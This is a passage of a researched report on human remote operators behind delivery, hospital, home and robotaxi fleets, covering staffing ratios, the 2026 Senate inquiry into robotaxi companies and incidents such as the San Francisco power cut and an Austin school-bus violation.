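Coco Robotics began with a person steering each robot remotely and added autonomy later. Its co-founder warned that food could go cold while one operator handled ten robots, which is a business argument for giving each operator fewer robots. Serve Robotics had one supervisor for every four robots on the streets when it talked of reaching hundreds. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither included records of how long robots waited for an operator.

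Serve is publicly traded, so it also has to report to investors. Its filings give the average number of "daily active robots" separately from the number it has built, along with the hours those robots were available for work. Dividing the whole fleet by the number of supervisors on duty would give a ratio much higher than four, because it would count inactive robots.

Kiwibot's robots, which delivered meals around the University of California's Berkeley campus, relied on more human work than their appearance suggested. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019 that workers in Colombia sent each robot new points to head for every five to ten seconds. Each worker could handle up to three robots and earned less than $2 an hour. The robots steered themselves between points, so a company could have called nearly all of their movement autonomous, even though the workers had almost no time to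 do anything else.

Astro's operators, working six years later on a different task, earn about $1.40 to $1.80 an hour on a 40-hour week. In both cases, pay was low enough that the company could afford to give its robots a lot of help, and customers could not tell by looking at a robot how much help it got.

### Hospitals, shop floors and night patrols

Hospital robots used remote support long before the current delivery fleets. Aethon, whose TUG robots carry meals, linen and medicines along corridors, has for years monitored them from a support centre in Pittsburgh. Corridors are easier to navigate than streets, but if a lift breaks down, every robot that needs it may need help at once, and the remote operator cannot repair it. Diligent Robotics' Moxi, which has an arm, also fetches supplies and samples. A late blood sample can delay treatment, so a hospital would need separate waiting times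 for samples and for supplies such as gloves.

Floor-cleaning robots often rely on people who are not counted in staffing ratios. Many of the large scrubbers in shops alert an employee in the building, who moves an obstacle such as a pallet or restarts the machine. The supplier may therefore need very few remote operators, because the customer's employees do the work, much as café staff load and untangle delivery robots.

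Security robots request human help even when they are working correctly. Cobalt Robotics built robots that patrolled offices at night and alerted a remote specialist when they detected something unusual, such as an open door or an unexpected person. The specialist could look through the robot's cameras and speak through it. These alerts are the service the customer pays for. Better navigation would not reduce them, and better detection might increase them. A break-in also needs an immediate response, so a security company has to keep more spare operators than a shelf-stocking service with the same number of calls.

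### Robots that work in people's homes

Homes vary more than shops, and household chores are harder than moving bottles. In October 2025, the US-Norwegian company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid robot. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried it that month and reported that a person wearing a headset had controlled the robot during every chore she saw. Owners can book remote-control sessions for tasks the robot has not learned.

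1X is open about this arrangement, but others are less so. An MIT Technology Review investigation, summarised in DigiconAsia's *Academic report reveals hidden human labor in humanoid-robot demos* (2026), found that people often steer robots that look autonomous on stage or in marketing videos. A buyer could easily mistake such a video for evidence that the robot needs little supervision.

When an operator steers a robot through a chore such as washing up, the staffing ratio is one to one. If 1,000 households each book two hours of remote chores a week, the company has to supply 2,000 hours of steering. That takes about 12 operators at any moment if the sessions are spread evenly over the week. If half of those hours fall in the same three hours every evening, about 48 operators have to work at once during that period. The company can move some booked sessions to the afternoon, but it can't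 schedule unplanned help, such as when a robot drops a plate.

ABI Research's *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures* notes that 1X and many other companies present teleoperation as temporary and justify it by the lack of good training data. The Japanese startup Enactic has a similar plan. It has offered several dozen care homes teleoperated robots for menial tasks, and it would use the work to train AI models. Yamamoto of Enactic told AFP, in an article carried by SpaceDaily, that fine-tuning a model takes only 30 to 50 demonstrations of each task. That may be enough for picking up a cup, but the staffing ratio depends on how often the trained robot would fail in an unfamiliar kitchen, which the figure doesn't show.

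### What the operator can see

An operator who uses a shop robot to recover a can sees mostly drinks, but shop staff may also be observed. Microsoft describes another Telexistence product that uses sensors to track where employees are and what they are doing, and shows the results beside the robots' status. Robots on pavements film passers-by who never agreed to it, and robots in wards or bedrooms may film people who are undressed, ill or asleep.

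Remote access also gives intruders a way in. In 2022 the security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws in the system that controlled Aethon's TUG robots. The flaws could have let an attacker steer the robots and look through their cameras. Aethon issued fixes.

Recordings can cause harm long after a session ends. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that intimate pictures taken by test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner had reached social media, including one of a woman on a toilet. Contract workers who labelled the images for AI training had shared them. The testers had agreed to data collection, but probably not to having their pictures shared this way. Nobody was steering these robots remotely, but a company that keeps its operators' video for training runs the same risk.

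1X told the Journal that an operator could not connect without the owner's approval, that its software could blur people, and that owners could mark rooms as off limits. These protections are sensible, but owners have no easy way to test them. Blurring can also hide what the operator needs to see, such as a child's fingers in a drawer.

On-request support is better for privacy than continuous monitoring, because the camera feed can stay closed to operators until the robot requests help. Privacy also depends on where the operators work. Astro's advertisement requires office work, where a manager can at least control who sees the screens. BruntWork advertises its robot-controller job as remote. If that means working from home, an operator's family or flatmates could see into a stranger's ward or kitchen.

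### Why "99% autonomous" does not fix a ratio

Take the delivery robot that met a fallen scooter in the first section. It stood still for 70 seconds, and an operator spent 40 seconds on its request, but nobody steered it. If this happens once an hour, the company can truthfully describe the same robot in several ways:

| What counts as "not autonomous" | Autonomy score |
|---|---|
| Time when an operator steers | 100% |
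| Time that an operator spends on the robot | 98.9% |
| Time when the robot cannot continue alone | 98.1% |

Only the middle row measures the operators' workload, and companies that advertise autonomy seldom explain which measure they mean. The percentage also depends on which hours the company counts. A robot that works ten hours a day and needs 12 minutes of help is autonomous for 98% of its working time, or 99.2% of the day if the company includes the hours on the charger.

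Even a well-defined 99% figure doesn't show how the remaining 1% is spread over time. It could be 36 seconds every hour or a full hour every 100 hours. The average workload is the same, but while an operator spends an hour on one robot, any other robot that needs help has to wait.

The method of supervision can matter more than all of this. If a company or a local rule requires someone to watch every crossing, even a robot that never needs rescuing takes up an operator's time whenever it crosses a road. A fleet could therefore be 99.9% autonomous and still need one operator for every three robots.

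A high autonomy score may even come from poor service. In the earlier example of heavy rain, 40 of 100 robots stood still, but six operators could help only six of them. A company that counted only the robots receiving help as "not autonomous" would report 94% autonomy for that hour. With three operators instead of six, more robots would have been stuck, but the score would have risen to 97%.

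## What robotaxi companies told the US Senate

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent seven developers of driverless vehicles the same questions about their remote staff. Companies can choose what to measure when they advertise their autonomy, and the shared questions limited that choice. The companies explained how operators share work, what operators can make a vehicle do and how long some operators work. They did not say how often the vehicles need help, which matters most for staffing.

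### Fourteen questions

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote on 3 February to Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, and to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which work mainly on driverless cars. Markey asked how many operators each company had and where, how often vehicles called them, and how often the answer changed the vehicle's plan. He also asked for details of every crash or near miss in which remote help played a part, and for copies of internal policies on staffing ratios and escalation.

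Because seven companies answered the same 14 questions, readers can see what each one left out, which is hard to do with an advertisement. On the day it replied to Markey, Waymo also published a blog post, in which it wrote that all its agents must have driving licences and that some work abroad. In its letter, it added that about half of its agents work in the Philippines and hold licences recognised there. Someone who had read only the post might have assumed that the licences were American.

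The letters are the companies' own accounts, and one senator cannot force a company to answer. Markey's staff based their report on the letters and follow-up correspondence, so any mistakes in them could carry over into the report. Six of the seven people who signed the letters work in law, public policy or government relations, and the seventh, Ryan McNamara, runs operations at Waymo.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its report on 31 March. The report found that all seven companies had withheld figures on how often their vehicles received help, and that only Waymo used overseas operators or had a substantial share of operators without US licences. It also criticised how widely latencies varied, and argued that a Waymo car's error involving a school bus cast doubt on the companies' promise that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

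### How Waymo shares its agents

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. When a car requests help, software assigns the request to a free agent certified for that type of task. The agent answers and returns to a shared pool, so their next request may come from a different car. Tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo gives the average time from request to answer, including latency, only as "a matter of seconds".

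Agents earn a certificate for each type of request by practising on recordings of real events and passing a test. Their accounts give them access only to the tools they are certified to use. This stops untrained agents from answering difficult requests, but it also divides the pool of available agents, because someone who can only check cabins cannot help a car that needs a path. In the earlier queueing example, splitting six operators into two teams raised the average wait from 7 seconds to 27. The effect at Waymo depends on how many certificates each agent holds, which the company did not disclose.

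Waymo sends the hardest cases to its Event Response Team, made up of its most experienced agents, all of whom work in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect data for official reports and arrange towing. These cases can occupy an agent for much longer than a question about a parked van, so it makes sense to keep them out of the ordinary queue.

Waymo runs four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. If one fails, the system sends its work to the others, and the company can call in more agents. Suppose the 70 agents are spread evenly and busy 60% of the time (both figures are invented). If one centre failed, agents at the other three would be busy 80% of the time. If a damaged undersea cable cut off both Philippine centres, the remaining agents would have 20% more work than they could do. If the American centres failed,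 the Philippine centres could not take over the Event Response Team's work.

### Why 43 cars per agent is not a workload

Waymo's agents don't watch cars between requests, and no agent is assigned a set of cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes the company's 70 agents as "overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis", which could wrongly suggest that each person watches 43 cars.

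The ratio also includes cars that are parked or charging. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 cars would be moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent on duty. Fewer than 70 agents are available for ordinary requests, because the total includes the Event Response Team. Waymo also plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage, so the ratio may differ between a Friday evening and four in the morning.

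Keeping 70 seats filled around the clock takes about 290 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for leave and training. Waymo would then own about ten vehicles per agent employed. Waymo treats its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, so the ratio it uses for planning probably differs from the one that can be calculated from its blog.

The published totals put an upper limit on how much help the cars can receive. More than 400,000 paid trips a week come to about 34 trips an hour for each agent on duty. Even if agents never paused, they could spend an average of only 106 seconds on each trip, including the empty driving before and after it. If they were busy 70% of the time, they would have 74 seconds, enough for three or four answers of 20 seconds each. But the totals would also fit a fleet that needed one answer every ten trips, with agents idle for almost the whole shift.

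### Tesla, Zoox and Aurora

The other companies gave less detail, but their letters show different ways of dividing the work.

| Company | Most direct action an operator can take | Operators' location | Length of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Gives information or advice | Texas and Pennsylvania | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Suggests or approves a manoeuvre | Michigan | About 8 hours, including 80 minutes of breaks |
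| Motional | Suggests or approves a path | Nevada | Not given |
| Nuro | Gives limited input | United States | Not given |
| Tesla | Drives at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | 7.5 hours of work, plus an hour of breaks |
| Waymo | Suggests a path, or prompts a stopped car to creep at 2 mph (never used outside training) | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | Suggests a path | United States | Not given |

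Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when software assigns them one. They can talk to the passengers, change the car's destination or path, restart its systems, or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. If everything else fails, an operator can take direct control at low speed. Tesla says this lets operators move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. A delivery company might make the same choice, since five minutes of remote steering costs less than sending a technician across town.

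The Futurism headline *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* goes further than Tesla did. The company described direct control as a last resort for "rare cases", but did not say how often they occur. Futurism also cites a report by the news site Electrek that Tesla appeared to have staff following its robotaxis in another car. Markey asked about remote operators, and Tesla did not mention these staff. Like the attendants who walk behind some delivery robots, they would add to the number of people per vehicle but not be counted in the control centre's staffing ratio.

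Zoox tracks how busy its operators are in real time and, if necessary, transfers work to another centre, brings in more operators or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of vehicles could also work well for a fleet of service robots. In the earlier example of heavy rain, six operators could keep only 60 of 100 robots working, and robots waited about 11 minutes for help. If the company withdrew half the fleet before the rain, the same model predicts that 45 robots would be working and the average wait would be about 20 seconds. The company would lose a quarter of its output during the rain, but far fewer robots would block pavements. It would have to act early, because a stuck robot cannot drive itself back to the depot.

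Zoox was less clear about how its operators spend the time between requests. The company wrote that they monitor the fleet, but also that they are not "in the loop" until a vehicle requests help. Continuous monitoring would require more staff than on-request support, so comparing Zoox with Waymo requires knowing which one Zoox's operators do.

Aurora's operators work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four a week. That averages 42 hours, so four people can staff one desk around the clock. Long shifts mean fewer handovers but give operators more time to tire. Interiano writes that Aurora's operators must leave their desks during breaks and can take time off for fatigue. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. There is little evidence for choosing between these schedules, because none of the companies gave error rates by hour of shift and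 the laboratory experiments lasted 40 minutes at most.

### Who checks the operators

All seven companies said they log remote help. May Mobility also records its operators' screens and turns requests they could have handled better into training simulations. Tesla reviews selected sessions every week and takes an operator off duty for coaching if a reviewer finds a gap in their knowledge. At Waymo, team leads coach agents monthly using a sample of their answers, and all agents must recertify every six months.

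Sampling can catch habits more easily than rare mistakes. If one session in 10,000 contained a dangerous error, reviewers who checked 1,000 sessions a month would find one about every ten months. They could find more by starting with the advice that vehicles rejected, since some of it was probably wrong. Markey asked how often human input changed a vehicle's plan, which would have given some idea of how often vehicles followed advice, but the companies withheld that figure too.

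Waymo measures agents by their accuracy and handling time. If an agent makes a mistake, Waymo immediately suspends their certification until they have retrained. This prevents the agent from repeating the mistake before retraining, but an agent who expects to lose certification has less reason to report an error that nobody noticed. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report safety concerns or fatigue, and it investigates whether its software or procedures contributed to an error. A company could combine the two approaches by retraining agents who make mistakes without penalising those who report their own.

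Waymo (2025) reported that the German certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance over several months, including a visit of several days to watch operations. TÜV SÜD looked at how Waymo trained agents and whether they followed its procedures. According to Waymo's letter, the auditors also considered cybersecurity and checked that the work counted as remote assistance and not remote driving. TÜV SÜD concluded that Waymo followed the industry's best-practice document.

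The audit is stronger evidence than a company's description of itself, because outsiders watched the work. But following a procedure does not prove that there are enough people to carry it out. Waymo's summary includes no waiting times, error rates or tests with an unusually high number of requests. The letter mentions a visit to one unnamed facility, and the company has four. A month after Waymo announced the result, a power cut in San Francisco produced more requests than its agents could answer promptly.

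### The dispute over operators abroad

Waymo's overseas staff attracted the most political attention. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed their use at a Senate hearing the day after Markey sent his letters (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Concern came from both parties. On 16 February Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, asked the Transportation Department to investigate foreign operators on grounds of road safety and national security (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). The department said it would respond to him, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

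Markey argued that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. Foreign staff may also fall outside American cybersecurity and data-protection rules, and signals take longer to reach them. Waymo answered that its agents can only advise and that each car checks their advice. It also said that it encrypts the connection and requires a hardware security check to log in. It bans personal devices from the operations floor.

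The harm an intruder could do depends on the operator's tools as well as the country the centre is in. An intruder at a Waymo desk could suggest a path that the car might refuse, whereas a Tesla operator can steer the car, although Tesla's centres are in the United States. Even with the car's own checks, an intruder could ignore requests for help or give bad answers to many cars at once, and the cars might then block traffic. A foreign centre is also harder for American police and regulators to intervene in, which onboard checks cannot solve.

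Markey argued that anyone who influences a car on American roads should have passed an American driving test. Waymo replied that its Philippine agents learn local road rules and must have clean driving records and good English. A licence mainly shows that someone can drive, which these agents do not do. But it also shows some knowledge of road rules, and it is harder for the car to detect a wrong answer about a rule than a suggested path that runs through a parked van.

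But a US licence is only a rough measure of that knowledge. States issue their own licences, so an agent in Arizona may advise a car in a state where they have never driven. Motional allows a few operators who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability, which does not make them worse at understanding a street scene. A fairer test would compare the error rates of American and Philippine agents on the same types of request. Waymo should be able to make this comparison because it measures the accuracy of its agents' answers, but it did not publish one.

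The location of remote assistants has since become a selling point. In August 2026 the driverless-lorry company Bot Auto announced that it would use remote assistants in the United States (Guthrie, 2026, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*). For service robots, the case against foreign operators depends on what the robots do. An intruder in the Manila office where operators remotely restock fridges in Japan could spill drinks and look through cameras, while an intruder with access to hospital robots could block a corridor or film patients.

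### The number nobody gave

The companies gave several reasons for not saying how often their vehicles need help. Tesla and Waymo called the figure a trade secret. Waymo added that publishing it would show rivals how fast its engineering was progressing. May Mobility objected that its rate keeps changing and that companies count help differently, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro cited security and privacy as well as confidentiality. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies" and offered a private briefing on operational details.

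Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is not important, because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. This is a good reason not to judge autonomy by the number of requests sent, but it does not explain why Waymo could not publish the number that agents answered or the minutes they spent answering. Either figure would be more useful for estimating staffing.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, gave a less charitable explanation to Wired, in remarks quoted by Futurism, saying that the figures would show "how not-capable these systems really are". It is suspicious that no company published a low rate to impress customers. But even a company with good figures might withhold them, because the first to publish would invite bad headlines while its rivals stayed silent.

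Unclear definitions have already caused confusion. In its February letter, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited a former Waymo operator who said in 2021 that he had to "disengage" the driving system about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020. The operator may have been counting help requests as disengagements, but nobody outside Waymo can tell without the logs.

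Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Motional presents the change as progress, and it probably is, but these percentages don't show whether its operators have less to do. The total number of remote interactions would have fallen by almost nine-tenths if other kinds of help stayed constant, or risen to 15 times its earlier level if help with obstacles stayed constant.

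The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) called remote operators "not inherently unsafe" and a possible safeguard when it asked the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to investigate. A high rate of help could come from a car that requests it before doing something risky. The public would need to see the rate alongside waiting times and mistakes to know whether help was making the service safer.

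A regulator can avoid the problem of definitions by setting its own, as California's Public Utilities Commission has done. It counts a "stoppage event" when a driverless car stops for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo (2026) told the commission in January 2026 that its cars had logged 1,593 such stops in a single day in the area of the San Francisco power cut. Waymo gave the figure voluntarily but maintained that its regular stoppage data should stay confidential. It also warned that the count included ordinary traffic delays, and that only an expert reviewing each stop could tell whether the car had needed help.

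Five days before he wrote to the companies, Markey introduced a bill that would make them report unplanned stoppages and miles travelled (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). These reports would make it easier to spot a fleet that often gets stuck. They could still miss most of the operators' work, because a car that gets an answer in 20 seconds may never count as having stopped.

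## Incidents in which remote help was late or wrong

Companies can keep their request logs private, but people can see when a robotaxi stops in the road. Two incidents in the winter of 2025–26 are well documented in public records because city agencies or federal investigators collected their own evidence. In San Francisco, Waymo's agents could not answer requests fast enough, and in Austin an agent gave a car the wrong answer.

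### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car first sends a request to confirm that it may go and waits for a remote agent to reply. Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

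The timeline below combines Waymo's filing to the California regulator with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which compiles records from the emergency services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power |
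| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, but a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a street near a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and hurries to park its cars or call them back |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

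The outage peaked at about 3 pm, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, two hours before the requests surged. The sun set just before 5 pm, so darkness may have made the junctions harder for the cars to judge. Waymo did not offer this explanation, and heavier evening traffic could also account for the two-hour lag.

Waymo and the city disagree about whether the cars had trouble in the early afternoon. Waymo told the regulator that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that problems began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. The car at the substation supports her account, but one blocked street does not prove there was already a backlog.

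Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. Waymo told the regulator that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. In its summary of the hearing, the county transportation authority (SFCTA) mistakenly reported these stops as "over 1500" stalled robotaxis.

More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. A car that blocks a junction for half an hour and then drives away is included in the 96%, so the figure doesn't show that the stops were brief. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

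San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. City records show that first responders moved stuck cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two. SFMTA believes its count is too low because staff were busy with the emergency.

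City dispatchers also faced delays. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A passenger in a stopped car told Fortune (2025) that he gave up on customer support after about three minutes because other callers had overwhelmed it. If a storm stops a delivery company's robots, customers will likewise call about their food and the police will call about blocked pavements, just when the operators are busiest.

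### Why the answers came late

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty. If a confirmation takes 20 seconds, they can answer 12,600 an hour, more than the number of dark signals the cars crossed all day. A shortage of agents therefore explains the backlog only if confirmations took much longer than 20 seconds or few of the agents could give them.

An agent looking at a dark, crowded junction may need two minutes to find a safe moment, which would cut the 70 agents' capacity to 2,100 answers an hour. Seven hundred cars sending three requests an hour would use all of that capacity and leave nobody for Waymo's other cities. Some of the agents may also have lacked the certificate for this type of request.

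Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suggested three explanations before Waymo gave its own: the cars might have lost their connection, they might have rejected the agents' advice, or Waymo might have managed the queue badly. Waymo's account best fits the third explanation. But Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, so some cars may have been unable to reach an agent.

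Smith noticed in pictures from the evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam, an agent who answers requests in order of arrival may tell a blocked car to move. The agent has to free the car at the front first. Delivery robots queuing on a narrow pavement would cause the same problem, and software that treats each request separately would not detect it.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" in an interview with Fortune. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began to have problems. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, told the city's hearing that the company had not cancelled trips at once because it wanted to get passengers to their destinations. It had also relied on the electricity supplier's estimates of when power would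 return, which were too optimistic.

The timeline supports Koopman. Reports to the city peaked after the suspension, partly because cars that have stopped taking passengers still have to return to base through the same dark junctions. A delivery company should find it easier to suspend service, because its customers would go without a meal rather than be stranded in a car.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings says she wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would speed up answers only if they were trained for the requests that arrived and could start within minutes. In San Francisco, less than an hour passed between the surge and the suspension.

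### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars more context so they can cross dark signals there with fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. According to SFCTA, the company has given its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritizing problems.

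The alert could have saved much of the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. It is harder to judge whether removing confirmations is safe, because Waymo did not report how often its agents told a car to wait. If agents almost always said "go", the confirmations mainly caused delay, but if they stopped one car in 20, removing confirmations would send cars into junctions where an agent would have held them back.

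Marking blackouts fixes only the cause Waymo now knows about. An earthquake could bring down buildings, close roads and cut the mobile network at the same time, and cars would then send requests that the blackout marker would not prevent.

The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when city dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response. Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Cooper admitted at the March hearing that Waymo had performed poorly in December, and said that a line of communication now stays open for large events. A company could easily check such a promise by having the city's dispatchers call the hotline during an unannounced drill.

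### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car heading east along a street in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that was facing the other way and had stopped to pick up pupils. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the federal accident investigators' preliminary report, describes the incident.

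The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms, the hinged signs that tell other traffic to wait. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its agents the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the driver behind followed. There was no crash.

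Waymo maintains that its cars can reject bad advice. This car stopped correctly, but then drove on because remote staff gave the wrong answer to a question its software could not resolve.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which concerns earlier school bus violations, Waymo states that a car's systems for detecting people and avoiding collisions keep working while it passes a bus. The car in Austin might therefore have braked if a child had run out. The incident did not test this, but it showed that the car would follow advice to break a traffic rule that exists because a driver may see a running child too late to stop.

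The mistaken "No" sent the car past boarding children, whereas a mistaken "Yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting a little longer. A company could require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each agent independently made this mistake once in 1,000 times, both would be wrong once in a million. The benefit would be smaller than that, because two people looking at the same unclear picture will often make the same mistake. Alternatively, the car could wait until the bus drives off, which needs no agent.

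The investigators have not explained why the agent answered "No". The preliminary report does not describe what the agent could see, how long the answer took or how busy the agent was. Four vehicles had already driven past the bus, which could have made its signals seem inactive, but this is a guess. Employing only American staff would not have prevented the error, because the agent was in Michigan.

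### Passing buses without help

Other Waymo cars had passed school buses for a different reason. In the recall report, the company traced 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 to a software release. Waymo had designed its cars to get out of the way of buses. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. The company's description of the fault does not involve a remote agent. The software made the error without registering any uncertainty, so nothing triggered a request for help.

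Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks before the agent's mistake. On 6 November 2026, the road-safety regulator NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the violations it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The January case shows one way violations could continue after the fix, since better software does not correct an agent's answer. NHTSA has not established how many of the later violations involved remote help or whether the fix was inadequate.

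The NTSB had not determined a probable cause or issued recommendations by then. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the agency has added an incident from 25 March 2026 to the investigation. The NTSB has also published early findings about a crash in Santa Monica on 23 January, in which a Waymo car hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. This is useful evidence of remote help working, and the wrong answer in the Austin incident also came from Novi.

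### A fleet stops in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped across the city of Wuhan. Police began to receive calls at 8:57 pm and blamed a suspected system failure, Caixin Global (2026) reported. Some cars stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

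According to a police officer cited by GDN Online, passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Some passengers waited up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police reported no injuries, though *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang) mentions videos in which other vehicles appeared to have rear-ended stopped cars.

The first reports about the Wuhan incident did not establish what had failed. If it was a central computer or the connection to it, the operators may have lost contact with the whole fleet at once, and extra operators would not have helped. In San Francisco, each waiting car needed one short answer, and most eventually drove on. Cars that cannot receive an answer need people to drive out to them. A company that plans only for a long queue of requests is therefore unprepared for a failure like Wuhan's, in which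 requests might not reach the operators.

### Incidents with service robots

The record of a service robot incident is usually a bystander's video, a victim's account or a company statement. It rarely includes the log that would show whether the robot had requested help.

In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when she found a Starship delivery robot blocking the kerb ramp she needed. She wrote in CityLab that she was stuck in the road as the traffic lights changed. The university paused the trial. The robot was waiting to cross, so its software probably detected no problem and sent no request for help. An operator who was watching could have moved it, but would have had only seconds to notice her.

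The same year, a woman in Huntington Park, California, saw a fight and pressed the emergency button on a Knightscope security robot that patrolled the park for the police. NBC News reported that the robot told her to step out of the way and drove on. Its button was not yet connected to the police department, and the calls went to Knightscope, where no one could send an officer.

In 2022, a Serve Robotics delivery robot rolled through a police cordon in Los Angeles after a bystander lifted the tape. Press reports attributed the decision to the robot's human operator. The police were responding to a reported shooting that turned out to be a false alarm, so the mistake did no harm. An operator who sees only the lifted tape may take it as permission to pass.

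In January 2026, a train in Miami destroyed a Coco delivery robot that had stopped on the tracks. Coco blamed a rare hardware failure. If remote help is even a few minutes late, a train may hit a stopped robot before an operator can move it. Operators also cannot drive away a robot whose motors have failed, so the company needs a way to warn the railway.

### Five kinds of failure

These incidents need different remedies, and more staff would solve only some of the problems.

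| Failure | Example | Would more operators have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot sends no request | Waymo's cars passing school buses in autumn 2025; the delivery robot on the kerb ramp | Only if they had been watching |
| The answer comes late | San Francisco | Yes, if they were trained for the request |
| The answer is wrong | Austin; probably the police cordon in Los Angeles | Only if someone checked the answer |
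| The link fails | Possibly some cars in San Francisco or Wuhan | No |
| The robot stops in an unsafe place | The cars on Wuhan's ring roads; the robot on the tracks in Miami | Sometimes, by moving it sooner |

An incident can belong in more than one row. Late answers did so much damage in San Francisco because the cars waited for them in traffic. If the cars had pulled over first, the same backlog would mainly have delayed passengers. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably falls short of Level 4 automation. On this view, a stop should count as safe only if the vehicle can stay where it is until help comes.

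Measures that reduce delays can lead to more mistakes. Operators who hurry to clear a backlog have less time to look at each request, so they may give more wrong answers. If robots send fewer requests, the queue gets shorter, but they will sometimes go ahead when they should have waited. A company that reports faster answers after an incident should therefore also report how many of those answers were wrong.

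### What a handful of cases can show about frequency

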